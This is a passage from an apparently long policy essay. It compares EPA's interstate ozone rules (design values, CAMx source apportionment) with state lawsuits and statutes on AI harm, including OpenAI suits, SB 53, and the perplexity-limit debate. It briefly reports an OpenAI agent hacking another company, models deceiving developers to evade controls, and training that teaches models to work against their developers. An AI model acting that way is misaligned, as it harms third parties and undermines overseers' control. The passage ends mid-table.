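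They chose these theories after some large victories. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram that covered nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). New Mexico, which sued Meta separately, won a $567 million order to remedy a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million penalty.

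Consumer protection law also suits a state suing an outsider, because the claim concerns what the company told people inside the state. Boulder's lawyer made a similar point to the Supreme Court, saying the case was about deception and not emissions. But a deception claim depends on the company having misled people about a danger, so it would be hard to use against a developer that warned everybody of a catastrophe and then went ahead.

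The eight states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, they also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are safe. If a judge in Iowa granted this request, the order would govern research in California and decide the matter for people in 49 other states, who might want something different. A similar problem led the Supreme Court to adopt the source-state rule.

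OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections," that no system can be perfect, and that it would rather work with states on policies for the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all of the allegations may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. However, the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended. The eight suits are less than two months old, and Florida's suit spent much of the summer in the dispute over which court should hear it.

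### Identified victims and future victims

The strongest parts of these cases concern particular people, because a court can examine what the chatbot wrote, what the company knew and what happened next. Florida cites Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University (the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes both).

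The victims of an AI harm may not be users of the system. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In April, the law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in California. The complaints allege that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier. If so, the plaintiffs can point to an identified source, a prior warning and known victims, which is far more than Missouri had.

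What a state can claim is less clear when an agent attacks a company. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July, 15 states demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but a state would have to show some injury to its own public.

Suing over diffuse harm is even harder. Florida alleges that ChatGPT's users have lost critical thinking skills. Even if they have, each person's loss may be small, other technologies may have contributed, and many people use several companies' chatbots. Proving OpenAI's share would take something like source apportionment, the modelling EPA uses to divide smog among the places it came from.

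Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", a future harm that has no victim yet. Courts can issue orders against threatened harm, but they usually want evidence that it is likely and fairly close. Four advocacy groups tested this on November 12, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the developers' own statements, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

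Such statements help show that the companies foresaw the danger, but not which company would cause a catastrophe or what order would prevent one. A private plaintiff under this law must also have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the harm hasn't happened yet. The groups may meet this requirement, because California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can count as a loss what it spends to counter an unlawful practice.

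The groups sued in the host state, California, under that state's law. This avoids most of the arguments about borders, but California can change the law.

### How much liability can do

Lawsuits can change a company's behavior even if the host does nothing. The filter that the host had no reason to require costs 3 and prevents 25 units of harm. If the company expects victims, wherever they are, to recover even an eighth of that harm in damages, the filter would save it a little over 3, so it has a reason to buy one.

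Liability also requires no new agency and no advance agreement on what counts as safe. It can compensate the people who were hurt, which a Clean Air Act plan does not do. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents that a regulator without the power to demand them would never see.

For most harms, the main drawback of suing is that courts are slow. Georgia won in 1907 and was still seeking a limit on the second smelter's fumes in 1915. Boulder sued in 2018 and hasn't had a trial. Results also vary between courts. Nine state courts could each reach a different conclusion about the same chatbot, and a resident of any other state has to hope that somebody there sues or that OpenAI changes its product everywhere.

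For the largest harms, the company may be unable to pay. With $p$ and $L$ again standing for a disaster's yearly chance and its cost, the most that a company with assets worth $A$ can expect to pay is

$$p \cdot \min(L, A)$$

Florida puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion. Suppose all of this could go to victims, and that there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the company can expect to lose at most $8.5 billion. Even if the victims always win, it bears less than a tenth of the harm, much like the host in the first example.

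Insurance normally helps fill such gaps, but according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Ordinary lawsuits are a smaller threat. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) raised the possibility of bankruptcy, but a settlement as large as Meta's would be about 2% of OpenAI's value. That value isn't cash, though, and it could fall quickly.

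Money also can't undo some harms, and a right to compensation would be worthless if a catastrophe killed most people. A court order can't recall copies of a model that strangers have already downloaded.

Congress could also bar these suits without putting much in their place. When North Carolina lost against TVA, it could still turn to EPA and the good neighbor provision. If a federal AI statute barred state claims against developers and required only that they publish safety reports, an injured state would have neither a lawsuit nor a regulator to turn to. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported in June that the White House and Congress were negotiating limits on some state AI laws, though no bill text existed yet. Congress could prevent this gap with a *savings clause*, a provision that preserves state claims. The Vermont landowners could sue under New York's law because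 Congress had put such clauses in the water pollution statute.

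## Choosing the level of harm that triggers a duty

Missouri and Georgia each had to persuade a court that its harm was serious enough to justify an order. A downwind state using the good neighbor provision doesn't have to, because the air standard already defines how much pollution is too much. EPA sets that standard on health grounds alone, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance in doing so. EPA considers cost only later, when it decides who must cut emissions.

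### From a standard to a test at one monitor

The ozone standard is 70 parts per billion (ppb), but ozone levels change from hour to hour, so EPA reduces thousands of readings to one figure. For each day it takes the highest eight-hour average, and for each year the fourth-highest of those daily figures. The *design value* is the average of three years' fourth-highest figures. EPA then drops the decimals, as its *Air Quality Modeling Final Rule Technical Support Document* explains, so a monitor passes at 70.9 ppb and fails at 71.0.

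Suppose a monitor's fourth-highest figures are 74, 71 and 67 ppb in three successive years. They average 70.7, which counts as 70, so the monitor passes. If any one of them had been 1 ppb higher, the average would have been 71 and the monitor would have failed. The three worst days of each year don't affect the result, whether they reached 75 or 110. These choices are partly arbitrary, but anyone with the readings can calculate the same result.

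The four-step method looks ahead, so EPA also has to project design values. It multiplies a measured value from a base period by the change that its model predicts:

$$\text{future design value} = \text{base design value} \times \frac{\text{modelled ozone, future year}}{\text{modelled ozone, base year}}$$

The model therefore has to predict only the change accurately, not the absolute level. For the plans it issued in 2023, EPA started from readings centered on 2016, then ran the model with 2016 weather and the emissions it expected in 2023. At one monitor in Fairfield County, Connecticut, the base value was 82.0 and the projected value for 2023 was 72.9.

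EPA makes this projection twice, once from the average of the base period's design values and once from the highest of them, which represents weather that favors ozone. A *nonattainment receptor* fails on both the projected average and current measurements. A *maintenance receptor* is at risk of failing, either because its projected average passes but its projected maximum fails, or because its projected average fails but its current measurements pass. One monitor in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, had a projected average of 70.8 and a maximum of 71.7. It was a maintenance receptor because its average, which counts as 70, passed and its maximum failed.

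### The monitors that the model cleared

The modelling projected 33 receptors for 2023, 14 of them nonattainment and 19 maintenance. Some commenters told EPA that this looked too optimistic given current monitor readings. EPA found 49 more monitors that had violated the standard in both 2021 and 2022, although the model projected that they would pass in 2023. It listed these "violating monitors" as an extra kind of maintenance receptor, but used them only to confirm its findings, not to bring in more upwind states.

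Some of the gaps between projected and measured values were large. For one monitor in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, the model projected a design value of 62.3, but the measured values were 73 in 2021 and, on preliminary data, 75 in 2022. The monitor's fourth-highest figures in those two years were 79 and 73, so it could pass in 2023 only if that year's figure was 60 or lower.

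The list of 49 shows errors in only one direction because EPA was looking for monitors that the model had wrongly projected to meet the standard. At a few receptors, such as one in Yuma, Arizona, the projection was higher than the latest measurement. Still, EPA identified 49 of its final 82 sites through measurements, although it was forecasting a well-understood pollutant from years of readings. A forecast of AI catastrophe would have much poorer inputs, and there would be no monitors to show that a developer had been wrongly cleared.

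### What AI statutes count as harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and the European Union's AI Act all define the risks developers must manage and the incidents they must report.

| Law | Risk | Reportable incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | *Catastrophic risk*: a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control | *Critical safety incident*: harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's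 weights, or from loss of control; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | *Critical harm*: death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through such a weapon or through a model's unsupervised criminal conduct | *Safety incident*: critical harm, or an event such as stolen weights, failed controls or unrequested autonomous behavior that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of it |
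| European Union, AI Act | *Systemic risk*: a risk from the most capable general-purpose models with a "significant impact on the Union market" that can spread "at scale across the value chain" | *Serious incident*: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |

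The first version of New York's bill would also have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the definitions close to California's, including the threshold of more than 50 people. She signed the bill in December 2025 after reaching that agreement.

Authorities can count deaths and property damage wherever they occur, but the AI statutes' definitions also require that a model contributed to the harm. If a hospital's computers fail and patients die, somebody has to trace the cause before anyone knows whether the deaths count. An ozone monitor, by contrast, gives the same reading whoever is responsible, and EPA looks for the sources afterwards.

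California's definition also leaves out harm that accumulates. If a chatbot materially contributed to 1,000 separate suicides, no single incident would reach 50 people. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight, also falls well below that threshold. The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader, since one death is enough, but it triggers a report, not a limit on the harm.

For events that have never happened, the main gap is that none of these laws gives a probability, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "material". Under SB 53, the largest developers publish a safety framework in which they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly lets signatories write their own criteria for accepting a risk. Legislatures have thus decided how bad an outcome must be but left companies to decide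 how likely it may be, much as if Congress had declared asthma attacks unacceptable but let each power plant choose its own ozone limit.

The last kind of incident on California's list, a model that deceives its developer, is a more promising trigger because it can lead to a report before anyone gets hurt, though only if the developer notices the deception.

### Limits on the yearly probability of disaster

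Regulators of nuclear power and aviation do quantify likelihood. The nuclear figures below come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses them as goals and benchmarks, not as strict legal limits.

| Activity | Highest acceptable probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 a year | Severe damage to one reactor's core |
| Nuclear power | 1 in 100,000 a year | A large, early release of radiation from one reactor |
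| Nuclear power | About 1 in 2 million a year | Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living near the plant |
| Airliners | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Each kind of system failure that could cause a catastrophe |

The nuclear goal for people living nearby is the most like an air standard, because it is stated as the risk to a person where the harm falls. The Commission derived it by requiring that reactors add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people already face. The goal is easy to apply to a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because each person's yearly risk is then the yearly probability of the catastrophe. By this standard, the risk of such a catastrophe from AI development as a whole should be no more than 1 in 2 million a year. Spread evenly over 50 years, the Anthropic chief executive's 25% chance of a very bad future would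 be about 0.6% a year, more than 10,000 times the nuclear goal. The comparison is loose, because a future could go very badly without killing everyone.

Checking whether a developer meets such a limit is much harder than writing it down. Aviation regulators derived their figure from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

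$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. After $n$ years without a disaster, the highest yearly probability consistent with the record at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. Ten such years rule out only probabilities above roughly 26% (the approximation gives 30%, which is a little high for so few years). Ruling out anything above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years.

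Nuclear engineers avoid some of this wait by calculating the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and by pooling the experience of many reactors. Their calculations may still be too optimistic. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, there have been five severe core accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, though four of the five happened outside the United States, where its safety goals don't apply. Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI model, because nobody has a list of its parts with a known failure rate for each.

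A legislature could set the limit on the probability of harm, and an affected jurisdiction could reasonably want a say in it. But whoever estimates the probability would effectively decide whether a developer meets the limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept that probability limits are more principled than capability limits but consider the estimates too unreliable to decide cases directly. They recommend using a probability limit to help set capability limits, and relying mainly on the capability limits.

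### Limits on capability, and OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A capability limit applies to what a model can do, so it can take effect before the model has harmed anyone. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to set one for the whole industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

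To calculate it, a developer shows the model text that it did not train on and records the probability $q_i$ that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Over $N$ pieces,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q_i$$

and perplexity is $e$ raised to that power. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity *pretraining loss*, because they use it to follow the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

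According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace but about five months at the new one, so anybody who wants a limit in that range has little time to agree on it.

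On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on this measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they don't give a number for it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, and they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

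Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

First, a limit on loss misses the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on a composite measure of capability, while o3 scored 149, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

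Kaplan thinks a developer could also cheat, at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

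Ivanov examined 19 openly released reasoning models to estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress. At a fixed perplexity, capability still rose an estimated 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to focus entirely on the other stages. Halving the speed would still be substantial, so Kaplan's first objection is more a reason to add other measures than to drop this one. Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

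A more basic weakness of perplexity as an equivalent of an air standard is that the developer measures it at the source, so an affected jurisdiction can't check it as Connecticut can check its own air. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from a private sample of its own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that levels can't be compared between companies because each uses its own data and units. Companies could make them comparable by agreeing on a common test, ideally one that an outside body runs and keeps secret.

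Perplexity can be used for harms that have never happened, because a developer can measure it before any disaster. But unlike ozone levels, which health studies connect to illness, perplexity has no established link to danger. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Under OpenAI's proposal, the companies would also agree on the limits among themselves, although Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

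### What happens without a standard

A usable standard for catastrophic AI risk would need to combine a limit on the probability of severe harm with a way to decide when a developer must show that it meets the limit. For example, it might cap the yearly chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people at 1 in 10,000, and use capability tests to decide when the duty applies. No government has adopted such a rule.

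The good neighbor provision requires nothing for carbon dioxide because there is no air standard for it, and so no violation for a monitor to record. This is true even though EPA can measure a power plant's carbon dioxide very accurately and knows which state the plant is in.

The same would happen with AI. Suppose investigators could prove that one developer's models accounted for 30% of the cyberattacks on Australian hospitals. Without a threshold for how much harm is too much, that proof would not establish whether the developer had to reduce its contribution, or by how much. The host government could say that its own rules were adequate, and a higher government with the power to step in would have no agreed test for judging whether they were.

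## Measuring how much of a state's smog comes from each other state

Once EPA has its list of receptors, it uses a computer model to estimate how much of the ozone at each one came from each state. Monitors can't measure this, because ozone formed from Ohio's exhaust is the same gas as ozone formed from Connecticut's. EPA uses the results of this *source apportionment* to determine which upwind states become linked.

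### Following emissions through the model

The model is CAMx (the Comprehensive Air Quality Model with Extensions), which simulates how pollutants form, travel and disappear. The consulting firm Ramboll maintains and regularly updates it. Ramboll's *CAMx User's Guide* (2026) accompanies version 7.40, while EPA used version 7.10 for the federal plans it issued in 2023.

The work starts with an emissions inventory, which estimates how much nitrogen oxide and organic vapor enters the air in each place each hour. Large power plants measure much of what leaves their chimneys, but nobody measures every car or lawnmower, so the figures for those sources come from other models. To get an inventory for 2023, EPA also had to project the whole 2016 inventory forward.

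A separate weather model reconstructs the wind, temperature, moisture and rain of 2016, hour by hour. EPA used the same weather for 2023, so each state's estimated share depends on the winds of a single summer.

CAMx then divides the country into squares 12 kilometers (about 7.5 miles) on a side, and divides the air above each square into 35 layers, up to a height of about 17.5 kilometers. In each of the resulting boxes, the program adds new emissions, moves air to and from neighboring boxes, calculates the chemical reactions, and removes what settles out. A global model estimates the pollution that blows in from outside the map.

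These steps alone give only a total for each box. To divide that total, EPA uses an add-on called OSAT (Ozone Source Apportionment Technology), which tags each state's emissions and tracks them through the chemistry. Ozone forms from nitrogen oxides and organic vapors, and one of the two is usually in short supply. OSAT identifies which one by comparing how fast two by-products, hydrogen peroxide and nitric acid, form. It then attributes the new ozone to the sources of the scarce ingredient.

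Suppose 10 ppb of ozone forms in one box where nitrogen oxides are scarce, and 60% of those nitrogen oxides came from New York, 30% from New Jersey and 10% from Pennsylvania. OSAT tags 6 ppb of the ozone to New York, 3 to New Jersey and 1 to Pennsylvania. The tagged ozone then drifts on, and some breaks down along the way.

EPA gave a separate tag to each of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. Other tags covered vegetation and soil, fires, lightning, ships and drilling platforms, tribal lands, Canada and Mexico together, and air from outside the modeled area. Since all the ozone has a tag, the tagged amounts add up to the model's total in every box at every hour.

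### The formula

EPA does not use the tagged amounts directly. It uses them to divide up the projected design value:

$$\text{state's contribution} = \text{projected design value} \times \frac{\text{average ozone tagged to the state}}{\text{average modelled ozone}}$$

Both averages cover the ten days with the highest modelled ozone at that monitor. If the model's ozone averages 70.0 ppb over those days and 12.38 ppb of that is tagged to New York, New York's share is 17.7%. With a projected design value of 73.3 ppb, its contribution is 12.96 ppb.

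EPA drops everything after the second decimal place, so a contribution of 0.699 becomes 0.69. It also requires at least five of the ten days to reach 60 ppb, to avoid basing the shares on days with fairly clean air. One receptor, in King County, Washington, had too few such days, so EPA calculated no contributions for it.

### The monitor at Westport, Connecticut

Westport lies on Long Island Sound, northeast of New York City. This is how EPA divided up the monitor's projected design value for 2023:

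| Source of the ozone | Contribution (ppb) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 12.96 | 17.7% |
| New Jersey | 8.38 | 11.4% |
| Pennsylvania | 6.00 | 8.2% |
| Connecticut itself | 2.52 | 3.4% |
| Ohio | 2.05 | 2.8% |
| Michigan | 1.44 | 2.0% |
| West Virginia | 1.37 | 1.9% |
| Indiana | 1.16 | 1.6% |
| Virginia | 1.16 | 1.6% |
| Maryland | 1.13 | 1.5% |
| Kentucky | 0.84 | 1.1% |
| 37 other states and the District of Columbia | about 5.3 | 7% |
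| Air from outside the map | 19.42 | 26.5% |
| Vegetation and soil | 5.54 | 7.6% |
| Canada and Mexico | 2.27 | 3.1% |
| Ships and platforms, fires, lightning | 1.71 | 2.3% |
| **Total** | **73.3** | |

Upwind states together supplied 41.80 ppb, which is 57.0% of all the ozone at the monitor and 94.3% of the part that came from human activity in the United States.

The contribution threshold was 0.70 ppb, or 1% of the standard, though some states preferred 1 ppb. Ten upwind states, from New York down to Kentucky, reached the threshold and were therefore linked to Westport. Illinois, at 0.67 ppb, fell just below it. The ten linked states account for about 87% of the upwind total.

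Connecticut's complaint is understandable. If it shut down every engine, boiler and factory in the state, eliminating its entire 2.52 ppb contribution, the monitor's design value would fall to 70.78 ppb, which EPA counts as 70, and the monitor would only just pass. In a year with weather that favors ozone, for which EPA projected 73.6 ppb, the monitor would fail even without Connecticut's emissions.

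Westport is an extreme case, however. It had the largest upwind share of any receptor that the model projected for 2023. Here it is beside four others, with rounded figures:

| Receptor | Home state (ppb) | Other states (ppb) | Everything else (ppb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westport, Connecticut | 2.5 | 41.8 | 29.0 |
| Kenosha County, Wisconsin | 5.5 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| Harris County (Houston), Texas | 31.2 | 7.8 | 36.0 |
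| Douglas County, Colorado | 15.7 | 5.7 | 49.9 |
| Yuma, Arizona | 3.0 | 7.0 | 60.4 |

Most of the Houston ozone that any state could control comes from Texas. In Yuma, ending all human emissions in the 48 contiguous states would remove less than 10 of the 70 ppb of ozone, assuming ozone fell by exactly the amounts tagged to those emissions. The good neighbor provision can help Connecticut a great deal but Arizona very little.

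### Ozone formed jointly with natural emissions

Trees give off organic vapors, especially on hot days, and these react with nitrogen oxides from car exhaust to form ozone. Neither source would have produced that ozone alone, so it isn't obvious which should get the tag.

The basic OSAT rule attributes ozone to the source of whichever ingredient was scarce. If the vapors were scarce and came from a forest, it attributes the ozone to the forest. EPA uses a variant called APCA (Anthropogenic Precursor Culpability Analysis), which attributes ozone formed from a human and a natural ingredient to the human source. APCA attributes ozone to nature only if both ingredients were natural, so Westport's 5.54 ppb from vegetation and soil includes only ozone that formed without any human ingredient.

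This makes sense for a regulator, who can limit exhaust but can't do much about trees. But it is a decision about responsibility, so better measurements couldn't prove it right or wrong. It also tends to raise the states' figures, and a small increase can matter to a state close to 0.70.

The choice is also easy to get wrong. Allen, Underhill and colleagues (2021), in *How much do various sources and states contribute to ambient ozone amounts*, ran CAMx for a group of northeastern and mid-Atlantic states that work together on ozone. They turned APCA on but left a related setting at its default. Their preliminary analysis suggested that this probably understated the human contribution, especially where the supply of vapors limited ozone formation.

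### Tagging a source and switching it off

The calculations for Connecticut and Yuma assumed that if a state stopped emitting, the ozone tagged to that state would disappear and nothing else would change. This is only roughly true, because ozone doesn't rise and fall in proportion to the pollutants that form it.

If two upwind states each send 50 units of nitrogen oxides to a monitor, they might together produce 30 ppb of ozone there. Either state's 50 units alone would produce 24 ppb, because the first units make much more ozone than the later ones.

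| Who is emitting | Ozone from A and B (ppb) |
|---|---|
| Both states | 30 |
| Only A | 24 |
| Only B | 24 |
| Neither | 0 |

Tagging divides the 30 ppb equally, 15 to each state. But if A shuts everything down, ozone falls by only 6 ppb, and the same is true of B. Those two cuts total 12 ppb, leaving 18 ppb that neither state could remove alone. So A is right that its emissions make a difference of only 6 ppb, even though the downwind state is also right that half of the ozone came from A.

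The gap is wider still where nitrogen oxides are plentiful and vapors are scarce, as in many city centers. A modest cut in nitrogen oxides there may leave ozone unchanged or even raise it, so a source can have a positive tagged contribution even though switching it off would raise ozone. Allen and colleagues found that ozone formation limited by vapors was still substantial near Long Island Sound, where the Connecticut monitors with the worst readings are.

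EPA once did the calculation both ways. EPA's *Air Quality Modeling Technical Support Document for the NOx SIP Call* (1998), written for an earlier regional program, estimated how much upwind states added to the worst hours of ozone in the New York City area. For the switching-off method, EPA removed all of one state's human emissions, ran the model again and compared the results. These are the largest contributions it found in any hour:

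| Upwind state | Switched off (ppb) | Tagged (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| Virginia | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Ohio | 5.4 | 14.9 |
| North Carolina | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| Kentucky | 2.6 | 9.7 |
| Tennessee | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The two methods also rank the states differently. West Virginia comes first when EPA switches off each state's emissions, but falls behind Virginia and Ohio when EPA tags them. One of EPA's cut-offs for dismissing a state at the time was a peak contribution below 2 ppb, and Tennessee was below it by one method and well above it by the other.

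Part of the gap comes from the models, because EPA used CAMx for tagging and a different model for switching off emissions. EPA judged the two models about equally accurate, though CAMx gave somewhat higher ozone in the worst hours. It concluded that tagging generally produces larger contribution estimates and that no technical evidence showed either method to be clearly better.

Tagging covers every state in a single model run, while switching off emissions takes a new run for each state, and in 1998 EPA did that for only 15 states. The tagged amounts also add up to the total, so all of the ozone is attributed to a source.

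Switching off is closer to what a court asks in a lawsuit, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. But in the example, a court that asked this about A and B separately would hold each responsible for 6 ppb and nobody for the other 18. Tagging seems better suited to a law about states that "contribute" to a problem together. It is a poor guide to what a particular cut would achieve, so to estimate that, EPA ran the model again with the cuts included.

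### Which days count

Wind direction varies from one smoggy day to the next, so the states that contribute most to a place's smog can change too, and averages over ten days hide these differences. In Allen and colleagues' results for Beltsville, Maryland, much of the ozone on one July day came from Virginia, and a week later Pennsylvania was the main outside source.

To see how much this matters, they applied the 0.70 ppb threshold to a monitor in Greenwich, Connecticut, in six ways. The counts of states include Connecticut itself.

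| What they compared with the threshold | States that reached it |
|---|---|
| Average contribution on all days with modelled ozone above 71 ppb | 8 |
| Average contribution on the ten highest days, as in EPA's formula | 9 |
| Average contribution on the four highest days | 10 |
| Contribution on the single highest day | 12 |
| Average of the state's four largest contributions on days above 71 ppb | 14 |
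| The state's largest contribution on any day above 71 ppb | 17 |

Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky, North Carolina and Texas each contributed more than the threshold on at least four days of unhealthy air, but low contributions on other days could bring their ten-day averages below it. Allen and colleagues would still look at ten or more days but average only a state's four largest contributions. A good argument for this is that the ozone standard depends on each year's fourth-highest day, so a state that contributes heavily on only a few days can still cause a violation. But if the model overestimates contributions on some days and underestimates them on others, a state's four largest will tend to come from days when the model overestimated.

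### An error of 8 ppb and a threshold of 0.70

EPA tested the model's accuracy by comparing its results for 2016 with what the monitors recorded that year. At Westport, on days with more than 60 ppb of ozone, the model was wrong by an average of 8 ppb. This is more than ten times the threshold and more than nine times the contribution that linked Kentucky to the monitor.

That comparison makes the model look a little worse than it is. The errors at Westport went in both directions and nearly canceled, so the model was only about 1 ppb too low on average. The average size of the errors, regardless of direction, was 8 ppb, or 11% of the measured ozone. That is good by the standards of the field, since only about the best third of past studies kept this figure below 15%.

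EPA's main answer is that it uses the model in a "relative sense". The formula takes only a percentage from the model and applies it to a design value that starts from real measurements. If the model underestimates everything by 10%, each state's share stays the same.

But this works only if the model is wrong about every source by the same proportion. Suppose the real ozone is 70 ppb, with 40 from the states and 30 from elsewhere. A model that correctly estimates the states' 40 ppb but estimates only 20 from elsewhere will attribute two thirds of the ozone to the states. The formula then assigns them 46.7 ppb instead of 40. A state whose true contribution was 0.63 ppb would be assigned 0.73 and become linked.

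The version of the model that EPA used when it proposed the 2023 plans badly underestimated ozone in some regions, including by 21% in the Upper Midwest on high-ozone days in May and June. EPA tried adding nitrogen oxides from lightning, updating the emissions from vegetation, and using a different global model for the air coming in from outside the modeled area. All three changes helped, but the new global model made by far the biggest difference. Much of the error had therefore come from how the incoming air was modeled, and an error that comes mostly from one source does not cancel out.

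A comparison between versions is kinder to EPA. EPA's *Air Quality Modeling Technical Support Document* (2020), for an earlier round of rules, used an older version that was on average 5.7 ppb too low at Westport on high-ozone days. Both versions calculated the shares from projected emissions for 2023, so dividing each contribution by its design value makes them comparable:

| Source of Westport's ozone | Share in the older version | Share in the newer version |
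|---|---|---|
| New York | 18.4% | 17.7% |
| New Jersey | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| Pennsylvania | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Ohio | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Kentucky | 1.11% | 1.15% |
| Illinois | 1.03% | 0.91% |
| Air from outside the map | 26.8% | 26.5% |

The average underestimate shrank by almost 5 ppb, but the states' shares barely changed. Among the eleven upwind states with the largest contributions, Ohio's share changed the most, by about 14% of its earlier value. At Westport, the relative method therefore worked roughly as EPA says it does. However, the two versions have a lot in common, including the weather of 2016, so both could contain the same mistake, which this comparison can't reveal.

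The other half of the formula, the projected design value, is easier to check, because monitors eventually measure the real one. The older version's projections for 2021 covered four receptors:

| Receptor | Projected for 2021 (ppb) | Measured in 2021 (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| Westport, Connecticut | 78.5 | 80 |
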